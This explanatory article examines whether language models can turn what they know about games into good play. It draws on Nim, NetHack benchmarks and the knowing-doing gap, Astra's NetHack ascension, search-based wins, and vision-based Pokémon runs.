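# Knowledge versus ability in language models: whether memorised game knowledge can be turned into successful play

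## Knowing a game and being able to play it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict how a text continues by training on very large collections of text. Much of that text concerns games, including rulebooks, strategy guides, forum discussions, walkthroughs and move-by-move records of matches. A trained model can usually explain the rules of chess or list the dangers of a dungeon game, but models have often played badly the games they explain well. Games are convenient for studying this mismatch because their rules are fixed and their outcomes are clear. In small games, a computer can also calculate the best move in every position.

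Game knowledge is what a model can state about a game when asked, including rules, facts, strategies and known positions. Playing ability is how well the model chooses actions during play, which testers measure by progress, wins, move quality or the number of actions. A model may correctly state what it should do and then do something else. Researchers who tested models on the dungeon game NetHack called this the knowing-doing gap.

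### From text to moves

Training can teach a model to make moves in a game as well as to describe it. *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022) describes training BERT, an early language model, on Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing objects from heaps. The training data were records of games between an expert program, which followed fixed rules, and an opponent that moved at random. BERT learned to make the expert's moves. But three heaps of at most ten objects allow only 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 positions, so a player could succeed by remembering what the expert did in each. That would be memorisation, which is success that depends on having met the same or a very similar case in training, rather than generalisation, which is success on cases unlike those in training.

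A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to play a game. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this software the harness. It writes the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the state. In a game, the harness gives the model the current position, the model names an action, the harness carries it out, and this repeats until the game ends. In long games the harness also controls how much of the history stays in the prompt. It may replace the full history with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction.

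Small choices in a harness can decide games, so a score reflects the harness as well as the model. *Skill Issue* (2026), which compares play in different languages, has models write a Nim move as a pair of numbers, the heap and the quantity, with heaps numbered from zero. A model that starts counting at one will take objects from the wrong heap, however well it understands Nim. In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) acted as the harness themselves, copying text by hand between ChatGPT and the text adventure Zork. ChatGPT often refused to suggest an action unless it saw a list of legal ones, so they supplied the list. When it named several actions, they took the first.

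### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used chess to distinguish knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent can recite them all and may still play stupidly, because choosing and applying the right maxim are themselves things that people do well or badly. Ryle argued that if every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering some truth, none could ever begin. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, added the reverse case of a boy who learns chess by watching and knows how to play but cannot state the rules. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued instead that knowing how is itself a kind of knowledge of facts. On a simple version of their view, to know how to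 swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. One objection is that a person can learn this by watching a swimmer and still be unable to swim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, many defenders answer that the swimmer must grasp the fact in a distinctively practical way, a notion that critics find obscure. Both sides allow that someone can recite true statements about a task and be unable to perform it, so language models can be tested for this gap without settling the dispute.

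### A worked example: Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5

On each turn, a Nim player removes one or more objects from a single heap. In the standard game, whoever takes the last object wins. Charles Bouton published the winning strategy in 1901, and *New Evolutionary Computation Models and their Applications to Machine Learning* (2021) describes it as a calculation on the heap sizes called the "exclusive or". The player writes the heap sizes in binary and, for each column, records 1 if the column has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

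| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result is binary 010, or 2. A player who faces a result of zero loses against correct play, so the aim is to leave the opponent with zero. To do that, the player replaces one heap with the exclusive or of that heap and 2. The heap of 3 becomes 1, which the player can achieve by taking two. The heaps of 4 and 5 would have to grow to 6 and 7, but players cannot add to a heap in Nim, so taking two from the heap of 3 is the only winning move among the twelve legal ones.

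That move leaves 1, 4 and 5. Any reply changes exactly one heap, so it makes the result non-zero again. The player can always restore the zero, because some heap has a 1 in the leftmost column where the result has a 1, and replacing that heap makes it smaller. If the opponent removes the whole heap of 5, the player cuts the 4 to 1, the opponent takes one of the two remaining objects, and the player takes the last.

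A tester can ask a model three questions about this position. The first is how to win at Nim in general, which the model can answer by reciting the exclusive-or rule. The second gives the heaps and asks for a move. The model then has to recognise that the rule applies, do the calculation and turn the result into a legal move, though a random guess will succeed one time in twelve. The third describes the same position in other words. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, replaced the heaps with light bulbs that players dim. With bulbs at brightness 3, 4 and 5, the winning move dims the first bulb to 1. In another of their versions, players add stones until each pile reaches a target. Piles of 4, 3 and 2 with a target of 7 are the same position again, because the gaps are 3, 4 and 5, and the winning move adds two stones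 to the pile of 4.

Rada and Lisý used Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, in the variant where the player who takes the last object loses. Each model played 100 games per version against a perfect opponent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a best move every time, whether or not the game was disguised. GPT-OSS 120B, a weaker open model from OpenAI, did so on 98.0% of moves in plain Nim and 91.7% when it had to add stones.

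### Why a model that knows the game may still lose

Ryle noticed two ways a stupid chess player can go wrong. The player may not think of the maxim when it is needed, or may think of it and fail to follow it. Language models can fail in further ways, and the Nim position illustrates most of them.

| What goes wrong | Example at heaps of 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|
| The model does not recall the fact at the right moment | It explains the exclusive-or rule in a quiz, but in play it simply takes from the largest heap |
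| It recalls the fact and does not act on it | It writes that it should take two from the heap of 3, then takes one from the heap of 5 |
| It calculates wrongly | It gets 1 as the exclusive or and takes one object from the heap of 5 |
| It perceives the position wrongly | It reads the 5 as a 4 and removes the whole heap of 3, which would be right for 3, 4 and 4 |
| It loses track of what has happened | It calculates with a heap that the opponent has since reduced |
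| It plans badly | Nim hides this failure, because the rule makes looking ahead unnecessary |

A model may also recall a rule that doesn't fit the version of the game it is playing. In Nim with heaps of 1 and 4, the standard winning move is to reduce the 4 to 1. In the variant where taking the last object loses, that move lets the opponent win, and the player should remove the 4 entirely. A model that follows the better-known rule can play the variant perfectly until the last few moves and then lose.

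Language models plan poorly in Connect Four, a game in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each play ten games against a random opponent and ten against a search program of moderate strength. The models won every game against the random opponent but lost every game against the search program, after an average of 10.3 moves of their own. All three play Nim perfectly or almost perfectly. Rada and Lisý compare Nim with tic-tac-toe and suggest that current models apply a known formula more easily than they reason about threats on a board, and the Connect Four results fit that explanation.

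More calculation can improve a model's play even when its knowledge stays the same. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much text a model may produce while working out an answer. When Rada and Lisý raised it from low to high for the small model GPT-5 nano, the share of its tic-tac-toe moves that were the best available rose from 73.1% to 88.0%. The model's training had not changed, so the improvement came from better use of what it already had.

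A tester can find out which failure is at work by supplying what the model may be missing. *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave 32 models questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, along with the facts needed, a step-by-step plan, or both, and recorded how far the error rate fell. Facts helped more than plans on most of the question sets, but plans helped more in simple arithmetic. On harder mathematics, Li, Lin and colleagues suspected that the models could not use the plan. The same method can be applied to games. If a model starts to win at Nim once the prompt contains the exclusive-or rule, the problem was recall, but if it keeps losing, the problem is in a later step.

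### Five ways to separate knowledge from ability

The most direct test is to quiz the model about a game and then watch it play. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) includes two such prompts for a one-heap relative of Nim, one for only the number of items to take and another for the general winning strategy. A tester has to keep the quiz and the play separate, because a model that has just written out the strategy still has it in its context when it moves, which improves the play that the quiz was meant to be compared with.

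Testers can also keep the game the same and vary how familiar the position is. Tsai and colleagues gave ChatGPT the first 70 steps of a correct Zork walkthrough and asked where particular moves would lead. It answered 62.1% of the questions correctly when the route appeared in the walkthrough and 18.5% when they reversed the route. They concluded that ChatGPT had not formed a world model, an internal account of how the game's state changes with each action, and was relying on memorised text. The comparison works well because a reversed route is about as complicated as the original. In many games, rare positions are also harder, so a drop in performance could come from unfamiliarity or difficulty. ChatGPT in 2023 was far weaker than the models of 2026, so its scores are out of date, but the test design is still useful.

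Disguising a game removes the familiar words and keeps the winning moves, but a model can still recognise it. In the version of Nim where players add stones, GPT-5.4 named Nim in 75.7% of its reasoning summaries and GLM-5.2 in 71.3%. Rada and Lisý treat these figures as minimums, since a model may recognise a game without naming it. Recognising an old game under new rules is a real ability, but it doesn't show what the model would do without a known strategy. Disguises can also require more reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced about 4,800 tokens (pieces of words) per move in plain Nim and about 8,200 when the game became a story about characters fleeing across a grid. It made no mistakes in either, but a model with fewer tokens to reason with might understand the strategy and still fail to translate the disguised game.

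A model cannot have memorised a game that was absent from its training data. But once people publish the game and discuss it online, the next model may train on the answers. This problem is called contamination, which means that test items, or close relatives of them, are in the training data. Testers guard against it with a held-out set, a group of items that they keep from the public. Even a held-out game is unfamiliar only to a degree, because it shares features with older games, such as keys that tend to open doors.

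The last design measures learning over repeated play. In people, practice gradually turns explicit instructions into automatic routines. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) takes this account from earlier research on skill and extends it to the control of one's own thinking. Playing a game does not ordinarily change a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, so anything the model learns has to be in the text it sees, as history or notes. Rada and Lisý gave GPT-5 nano such notes for tic-tac-toe. The model alternated between 20 learning games and 50 test games, and they froze the notes during each test to measure what it had learned so far. After five rounds, it drew 86.8% of games against a perfect opponent when its notes included reviews of individual moves and a short list of general rules, and 81.8% with a plainer store of past moves. François Chollet, the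 creator of the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and this design comes closest to measuring that. The learning it measures also depends partly on the harness, which decides what to store and when to show it.

### Why one result at a known game settles little

A loss may come from any row of the table above or from the harness. The score can also be misread. GPT-5.4 won every game of Nim that could be won against a perfect opponent, but its record of 50 wins and 50 losses looks like chance. The games started from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, where the second player can always win, and GPT-5.4 moved second in half of them.

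Success is just as hard to interpret. Ryle considered a soldier who hits the bull's-eye and asked whether it was luck or skill. The answer depends on the soldier's other shots, and on whether he can still hit the target when the wind strengthens or the range changes. Winning more games of the same kind rules out luck but not memorisation. A program could play three-heap Nim perfectly with up to ten objects per heap by looking up each move in a table of 1,331 rows, but the table would be useless for heaps of 37, 58 and 91. The exclusive-or rule still works for those heaps, and gives the winning move of taking 60 objects from the heap of 91.

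## NetHack: from dying of known dangers to winning the game

NetHack is a dungeon game, first released in 1987 and played in a text terminal, where letters and symbols stand for monsters, objects and walls. To win, the player descends to the bottom of the dungeon, takes an object called the Amulet of Yendor, carries it back to the surface, passes through several more levels and offers it to the character's god. Players call this ascending. Death is permanent and the program generates a new dungeon for every game, so a player who dies starts again at the top of a different dungeon. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) write in *BALROG* that mastering the game can take years, even for people who use the NetHack Wiki.

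NetHack's wiki, strategy guides and source code are all public, so language models have very likely trained on them. But memorising a winning list of moves is impossible, because the program generates a new dungeon for each game. A model can learn from its training that certain food is dangerous, but during play it has to recognise when it is about to eat some.

### How BALROG tested the models

In November 2024, Paglieri and colleagues tested language models on BALROG, a set of six games. In the easiest, BabyAI, the player moves around a small grid and follows instructions such as going to a ball and picking up a key, which takes about ten moves. NetHack, the hardest, takes between 10,000 and 100,000 turns. MiniHack, another of the six, has short tasks that use NetHack's rules and monsters.

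At the start of a NetHack game, the model received a list of commands with a short note on each, some general tips and the goal of getting as far as possible. Before every move, the harness showed it a description of its surroundings, a map drawn in keyboard characters, and its current health and possessions. The model also saw its recent moves and the game's responses, up to 16 observations. Paglieri and colleagues asked it for one command each turn, but not for any reasoning first. If the command was invalid, the harness reported the error and carried out a default action, such as waiting or moving north.

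BALROG scores every game from 0 to 100. NetHack's own points are a poor guide to how close a player is to winning, because people have won with anything from a few hundred thousand to several million. Paglieri and colleagues instead used records of human games to work out what percentage of the people who reached each dungeon level went on to win. They did the same for each experience level, which measures the character's strength. A model's score is the higher of the two percentages for the levels it reached. If 3% of people who got as deep as the model went on to win, and 2% of those who became as strong, the model scores 3%. A character that never gets past the first dungeon level or the first experience level scores 0, and one that wins the game scores 100.

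A score of 3% therefore does not mean the model has completed 3% of the game. Because only the higher percentage counts, a model can also raise its score by hurrying down to levels where its character is too weak to survive.

o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, had the highest average score in NetHack, at 1.57%. Seven of the thirteen models scored zero. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the best single game, in a version of the test that added images, but reached only dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Gemini averaged 0.48% over five games with a standard error of the same size, which implies that this game scored about 2.4% and the other four scored zero.

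The same generation of models did much better in other games. Llama 3.2 90B, an open model from Meta, solved 43.9% of the levels in Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.64% over all six games.

### What the models knew about the dangers

Many of the NetHack games ended in deaths that looked avoidable. Models ate rotten food, or climbed the stairs out of the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game at once. To find out whether the models knew better, Paglieri and colleagues put five questions to seven of them outside the games:

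- Does eating rotten food have any consequences? (It can cause blindness, hallucination or instant death.)
- Does eating too much? (The character may choke to death.)
- What happens when a character goes up the stairs on level 1? (The game ends.)
- Is it a good idea to use a wand of invisibility on a monster? (No, because the monster becomes harder to fight.)
- Is it a good idea to pray to an angry god? (No, because the god will punish the character.)

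They graded the answers by hand against the wiki. They also graded whether the model concluded that a player should avoid the action, since a model can get the details wrong and still give the right advice. Then they checked whether the same model avoided the action in its games. The table below covers only the models that reached the right conclusion and counts partly correct marks as correct.

| Danger | Models that knew to avoid it (of seven) | Did it anyway | Avoided it | Never faced it |
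|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Eating too much | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Leaving by the stairs on level 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Making a monster invisible | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Praying to an angry god | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Rotten food is the clearest case of what Paglieri and colleagues called the knowing-doing gap. All seven models knew that a player should avoid it, but five ate it. The evidence about taking the stairs out of the dungeon is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. Six of the seven models left, but four of those six had not concluded that leaving was a mistake, so they may have lacked the knowledge. Only GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B knew and left anyway. This table shows no gap for overeating, because the only two models that overate did not know the danger.

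Across all five questions, models that knew about a danger and faced it in play made the mistake in 9 of 17 cases, compared with 6 of 7 for models that did not know about it. Knowledge may have helped somewhat, but the samples are very small, and the models that knew more may also have been better players for other reasons.

### Where the knowledge was lost

The questionnaire cannot show why a model that knew about rotten food ate it. A question about rotten food mentions the danger, and a question about whether to pray to an angry god nearly reveals the answer, but nothing raises the subject during a game. The model may have failed to recall the fact, or it may have recalled it and eaten the food anyway. Most of the models returned only a command, with no written reasoning to show which happened. Researchers have since used small games to record each step between knowing and acting.

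Forgetting could also explain some of the deaths. NetHack does not label corpses as fresh or old, so a player who wants to eat one has to remember when the monster died. A model that saw only its last 16 observations could easily have lost that information. It would then not have known that the corpse was old, even if it knew that old corpses are dangerous. In that case, a better record of the game would have helped it more than better knowledge of the rules.

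Paglieri and colleagues also report that models died from overeating although the prompt advised against it. The advice was in the model's context, so a failure of recall cannot explain these deaths. But the tip next to the eating command was to replenish food when hungry, and a model could easily fail to take that as a warning about eating when full.

Other failures had little to do with knowing facts. The models often ended up cornered in narrow corridors, where a player should avoid being surrounded. One kind of MiniHack task requires pushing four boulders onto four fountains, and a single careless push can leave a boulder stuck against a wall. No model solved any of these puzzles or completed the quests that require crossing a river of lava, for example by freezing it with a wand of cold or floating over it with a ring of levitation. To cross, a player has to find the right object, recognise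 its use and carry out several steps in order, so a model might fail even if it knows what each object does.

Paglieri and colleagues suggested that written reasoning, memory and further training might improve play. Written reasoning may already have helped o1-preview come first in NetHack. The researchers could not test whether showing the models complete human games would help, because a single game could take up more than 700,000 tokens of the prompt.

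### From 1.57% to a win

Progress after BALROG came from both new models and new harnesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 7% in a harness called BRAID. On BALROG's scale, that score corresponds to a point in the game from which about one in fourteen human players goes on to win.

On 30 January 2026 the blogger Kenny described in *Vaguely Aligned* building another NetHack harness and trying several models in it. The models struggled. Kenny had played NetHack on and off for years without winning, and wondered whether a model would win before Kenny did. At the time, Kenny expected success to depend on a carefully handmade harness that gave the model exactly the right view of the game.

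Less than eight months later, a model won using a harness that no person had written. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended on 21 September after 37,140 game turns. It played a dwarven Valkyrie, a sturdy fighter, in NetHack 3.6.7 on the public server Hardfought. It won on its third attempt, after coming close on the first. Kenny knows of no earlier recorded ascension by a language-model agent.

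Astra built the harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness presented the game as a terminal screen with some added structure. It let Astra send actions in batches, with precautions against blindly holding down a key, because a monster can appear halfway through a planned walk and a character that keeps walking may die. Helper programs did the tedious work. Astra kept its memory in files instead of one long conversation. It also played with what Kenny calls an open book, meaning it could consult outside material, including the game's source code.

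Several of these features address weaknesses in the BALROG set-up. At one observation per turn, a history of 16 observations would have covered about 1/2,300 of Astra's game. With files, an agent can note on turn 2,000 where it left a useful object and read that note on turn 30,000.

Helper programs can narrow the knowing-doing gap more directly, by applying a rule every time it is relevant so that the model doesn't have to remember it. For instance, a helper could check the age of a dead monster before each meal, even in the middle of a fight. The model would need to recall the danger of old corpses only once, when it wrote the helper.

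Kenny changed both the harness and the model between January and September, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Running one of the January models in Astra's harness, or Astra in the January harness, would help to separate their effects.

Three attempts are also too few to estimate precisely how often Astra would win. If its chance of winning each game were only 1%, it would have about a 3% chance of winning at least once in three games. With a 10% chance per game, that rises to 27%, and with a 50% chance, to 88%. The single win therefore makes a very low win rate unlikely, but it fits both an agent that usually loses and one that wins half the time. The near miss on the first attempt suggests that the win was more than a fluke.

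### Antithesis: winning by search

In November 2026 Antithesis, a company that sells software for testing other software, published a very different set of wins. Its NetHack work grew out of fuzzing, a method in which a program tries huge numbers of varied inputs to reach unusual states and expose bugs. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that the company's system finds a path to victory within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, the starting numbers from which NetHack generates its dungeon and random events. On the seeds where it succeeds, the median time is under two minutes.

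Ryan and colleagues argue that earlier wins, including Astra's, were narrow escapes that depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters. They have a product to promote, but part of the criticism is fair. Astra won once, with a Valkyrie, and that game isn't enough to tell how it would do with a weaker character. Ryan and colleagues wanted a system that could win repeatedly and quickly with any character.

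Language models contributed to the Antithesis wins, but in a different way from Astra. Ryan and colleagues describe their product as a way to specify a task partially and let search and optimisation fill in the rest, and they gave it to AI agents to use. The speed of the wins suggests that no language model was thinking about each move. To finish a game as long as Astra's in two minutes, a player would have to play about 310 turns per second. The agents' knowledge of NetHack could still matter a great deal, because a good description of what to look for makes a search much shorter.

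Death also matters less when a system can search for a winning path. Ryan and colleagues regard deterministic execution, in which the same inputs always produce the same game, as the bare minimum for beating NetHack with their method. It allows a search to return to an earlier point and try something else. Whether the search does this by loading a saved state or by replaying the earlier moves, a fatal mistake ends only one line of play. On Hardfought, a fatal mistake ended Astra's game, and the next attempt began in a new dungeon. The figure of nearly 80% therefore measures how often a search can find some way to win a given dungeon, which is easier than winning it on the first try.

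Programs had already won NetHack without a language model. According to Ryan and colleagues, bots had ascended twice by 2020, both times in an earlier version of the game. One of them, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting and manipulating the game's random numbers, but a patch soon blocked this trick. A NetHack win can come from hand-written rules, search or an exploit, and the result alone does not show which. This matters for Astra because its open book included the source code, where an agent can study both the rules and how the game produces its random events.

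### Whether memorised knowledge was enough

Astra's win shows that a language-model agent can turn available knowledge into tens of thousands of turns of successful play, which was far out of reach in 2024. But Astra could also look things up, so the win does not show that the knowledge stored in its weights would have been enough. The source code contains the game's exact rules, including details a model may never have learned or may remember wrongly. If Astra checked a rule before a risky action and then acted correctly, its success on that occasion came from reading the rule rather than remembering it.

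Human players often have the same open-book advantage. Ryan and colleagues call reading the source code practically a rite of passage for NetHack enthusiasts. Players with this access still take years to become good, so access to the facts cannot fully explain Astra's win. The BALROG questionnaire also suggests that knowing the facts is not enough, since five models knew that rotten food was dangerous and ate it anyway. A wiki page with the same warning would have told them nothing new. A page about leaving the dungeon might have helped the four models that left without having concluded that this was a mistake, but only if they had looked it up before climbing the stairs.

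The most likely explanation is that Astra was better than the 2024 models at noticing when a fact mattered, keeping track of the game and planning ahead, and that its files and helper programs supported all of this. Whether to count the tools as part of its ability depends on the question. Astra wrote the harness, so the design reflects its own understanding of what the game requires, unlike a harness made by a person. But Astra won with the help of programs, notes and reference material. The model alone, choosing one command at a time from its last 16 observations, might have done much worse. Changes to the harness have also had large effects on scores in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions.

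A closed-book run would be the most direct test. Astra would keep its files and helper programs but have no access to the guides or the source code, and it would play enough games, with several kinds of character, to give a reliable win rate. If it won about as often as it did with that access, the facts in its weights would be sufficient, given the tools. A version of NetHack with altered rules would test whether a model can learn from the game when its memorised advice is wrong. If rotten food healed the character and fresh food poisoned it, a model that learned from the game would start eating rotten food after a few meals, while one that relied on memorised advice would keep avoiding it.

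## Pokémon, Portal and Minecraft: games played through a screen

A language model can play NetHack as text, but most video games show the player moving images. Pokémon, Portal and Minecraft all have complete walkthroughs online, so a model that gets stuck in one of them rarely lacks information about the game. It also has to read the screen, judge where its character is relative to a door or an enemy, press buttons at the right time and remember what it has done over many hours.

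Most of the evidence comes from Pokémon. *Pokémon Red* and *Blue* are two versions of a 1990s role-playing game in which the player explores a region called Kanto, catches creatures and trains them to fight. *FireRed* is a 2004 remake of *Red*, and *Crystal* begins in another region, Johto.

### VideoGameBench in 2025

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, May 2025) tested seven models on ten games from the 1990s. Seven games were public, including *Pokémon Crystal*, the shooter *Doom II* and the adventure game *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*, and three were secret. The harness gave the model the raw screen, a description of the goal and controls, and space for notes. The rules forbade maps, labels drawn over the picture and data from the game's memory. Software matched each run's frames against a YouTube walkthrough to find the furthest checkpoint the model had reached.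 The score was how far through the video that checkpoint came.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score, 0.48%. Each reached one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through *Kirby's Dream Land*, and scored zero in the other nine games. GPT-4o also reached one checkpoint, worth 0.9%, by obtaining its first Pokémon in *Crystal*. Zhang and colleagues included the secret games to test generalisation, but every model scored zero in them. The models also scored zero in nearly all the public games, so comparing the two groups gives little evidence of whether familiarity helped.

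Models often responded so slowly that the screen had changed before they acted. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated three of the games, pausing the action while the model generated its response. The top score rose to 1.6%, but mainly because the average now covered three games instead of ten. Claude and Gemini again reached only the first checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land*, so slow responses cannot have been their main problem.

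Zhang and colleagues also set a strict cutoff, ending a run after about 2,000 steps without a new checkpoint, while public Pokémon runs have lasted tens of thousands of steps. Their prompt for *Crystal* wrongly described the opening of *Red* and *Blue*, in which the player starts in Pallet Town and chooses between Bulbasaur, Charmander and Squirtle.

### Whether the models simply could not see

Some failures were clearly failures of perception. In *Doom II*, Gemini 2.0 Flash kept shooting a dead enemy until its ammunition ran out. Others had more to do with memory. In *Crystal*, GPT-4o overwrote its notes and forgot its errand.

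In *Link's Awakening*, Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, wrote that it should move down to the door and leave the room. It then pressed "down" repeatedly without lining its character up with the door, and never got out. Zhang and colleagues compare this failure to the knowing-doing gap that Paglieri and colleagues described in NetHack.

They give two reasons why poor perception alone does not explain the model's mistake. First, the model had access to its earlier moves and the frames that followed, so it could have detected that pressing "down" changed nothing. They argue that even a person with poor eyesight would have realised that the door must be somewhere else. Second, the model's earlier output placed the door to the bottom left of the character, yet the model still moved straight down.

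The remark about the bottom left is the stronger evidence, because it was enough to suggest a better move, a step to the left. The repeated pressing shows that the model did not learn from feedback, which is different from failing to act on what it knew. Perception may still have contributed, since a model can see roughly where a door is without being able to tell how many steps away it is or when the character is in line with it.

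Zhang and colleagues also built practice games that require no knowledge of any published game. Gemini 2.5 Pro clicked all ten circles that appeared on the screen, so it could locate a simple object. But it solved only five of ten small mazes, each of which required fewer than ten steps.

A tester can reduce the role of vision by describing the game in text. *Orak* (2025), another set of game tests, does this for *Pokémon Red*. Adding the picture made little difference to GPT-4o, which scored 38.9 from text alone and 41.7 with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and six small open models scored zero. Poor vision cannot explain those zeros, because the models received the game as text.

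### Pokémon from 2025 to 2026

Two livestreams made Pokémon a public test of language models in 2025. David Hershey of Anthropic ran Claude Plays Pokémon, and an independent developer, Joel Zhang, ran Gemini Plays Pokémon. The table shows how much help the harness gave in these and later runs.

| Model and game | What the harness supplied besides the plain screen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red*, 2025 | Data from the game's memory, an overlay, a navigation tool and stored notes | Neared the third of eight gyms after about 35,000 actions |
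| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, May 2025 | Data from the game's memory, a map of explored areas, summaries, and helpers for routes and puzzles | Completed |
| GPT-5, *Red*, 2025 | A minimap, among other aids | Completed in 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *Red*, May 2026 | Marks on walkable tiles, a zoom tool, saved screenshots and notes | Completed |
| Claude Fable 5, *FireRed*, June 2026 | No maps, navigation aids or extra game data | Completed |
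| GPT-5.6 Sol, *FireRed*, by July 2026 | Nothing visual beyond the screen | Completed |

According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to work out its character's position again after every move and could not detect when the character had walked into an obstacle such as a tree.

Gemini's harness did much of this work for it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, describes a map that automatically recorded each tile Gemini explored and labelled it as, for example, water or grass. Separately prompted copies of Gemini planned routes and solved boulder puzzles, and another criticised the play every 25 turns. Joel Zhang, the project's developer, changed the harness during the first run. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* mentions one hint that came close to direct instruction, telling Gemini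 that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. On the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he asks viewers not to treat the runs as a benchmark, because Claude and Gemini had different tools and information.

The model still mattered a great deal. In the same harness, Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse than 2.5 Pro and often failed to find simple paths, even though it had the map as text. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 finished *Red* in about seven days, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 took more than 15. Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week* describes how GPT-5's setup included a minimap that helped it remember places.

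Claude took another year to finish. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because it ignored the key it needed, which was lying on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached the last dungeon, Victory Road, in about 30,000 steps, then got stuck for months on puzzles that involve pushing boulders onto switches. Opus 4.7 solved them and completed the game. Hershey had given it the zoom tool and the saved screenshots, but it could see the switches without zooming in.

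That history seems to support perception as the explanation, but a viewer who commented on the article disagreed. In the viewer's account, Opus 4.6 often noticed that the switch looked different from the tiles around it but dismissed it as decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, and the note helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its files. If the viewer is right, Opus 4.6 saw the switch but did not work out what it was for. Opus 4.7 had better vision, but in one puzzle nearly a day passed before it kept pushing the boulder left, even though its notes and screenshots showed a switch in that direction.

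In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had completed *FireRed* from raw screenshots. A month later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten *FireRed* with a vision-only harness. Neither company said in its announcement how the harness stored notes or how many steps the game took. Both models finished without the maps and game data that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed just to reach the early gyms.

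### Remembered facts that helped and misled

A model that is not given a map of the game may still remember one. The clearest evidence comes from the blogger Qingze Hu, who tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). Hu gave Fable 5 one screenshot per turn, its own notes and a tool for pressing buttons. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the recent history with a summary that the model wrote. Hu told the model in the prompt not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games. Fable 5 won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

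At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it would go to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to the professor. The game did not introduce the parcel for another 141 turns, so the model must have known about it from training, and it used that knowledge in its plan despite the instruction.

This kind of knowledge can save a lot of exploration. In *Red* and *Blue*, the way onward from Cerulean City is behind a small tree that the player has to cut down. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes Gemini's early lead over Claude to Gemini's remembering this exit.

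Gemini 2.5 Pro also spent many hours in *Blue* looking for tea, an item it had memorised from *FireRed* that does not exist in *Blue*. In both games a thirsty guard blocks the road, but in *Blue* the player has to bring him a drink from a vending machine instead of tea. Claude models made a similar mistake in Cerulean City, where they took the blue-roofed Pokémon Center for a shop because shops have blue roofs in later games.

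The prompt for Gemini's second run told it to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. *Gemini 2.5* reports that this avoided several mistakes carried over from other versions of the game, but may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge in a few important places. Hu's run shows that this kind of instruction doesn't reliably suppress recall, so testers can't use it to measure how a model would play without that knowledge.

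Gemini also put a familiar fact to new use in a situation that no walkthrough could have covered. It landed on one of two tiles on a sloping road where its harness pressed buttons too slowly to escape. After four hours of failed attempts, it got out by using Fly, a move that players normally use to travel to a town they have already visited.

### The same model in an unfamiliar Pokémon game

In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu (2026) then kept the same model, Fable 5, and the same harness but switched to a fan-made game released in January 2026, in which the player joins the villains of the original. The game is built on *FireRed*, but its story was essentially absent from the training data. Each run lasted 2,000 turns.

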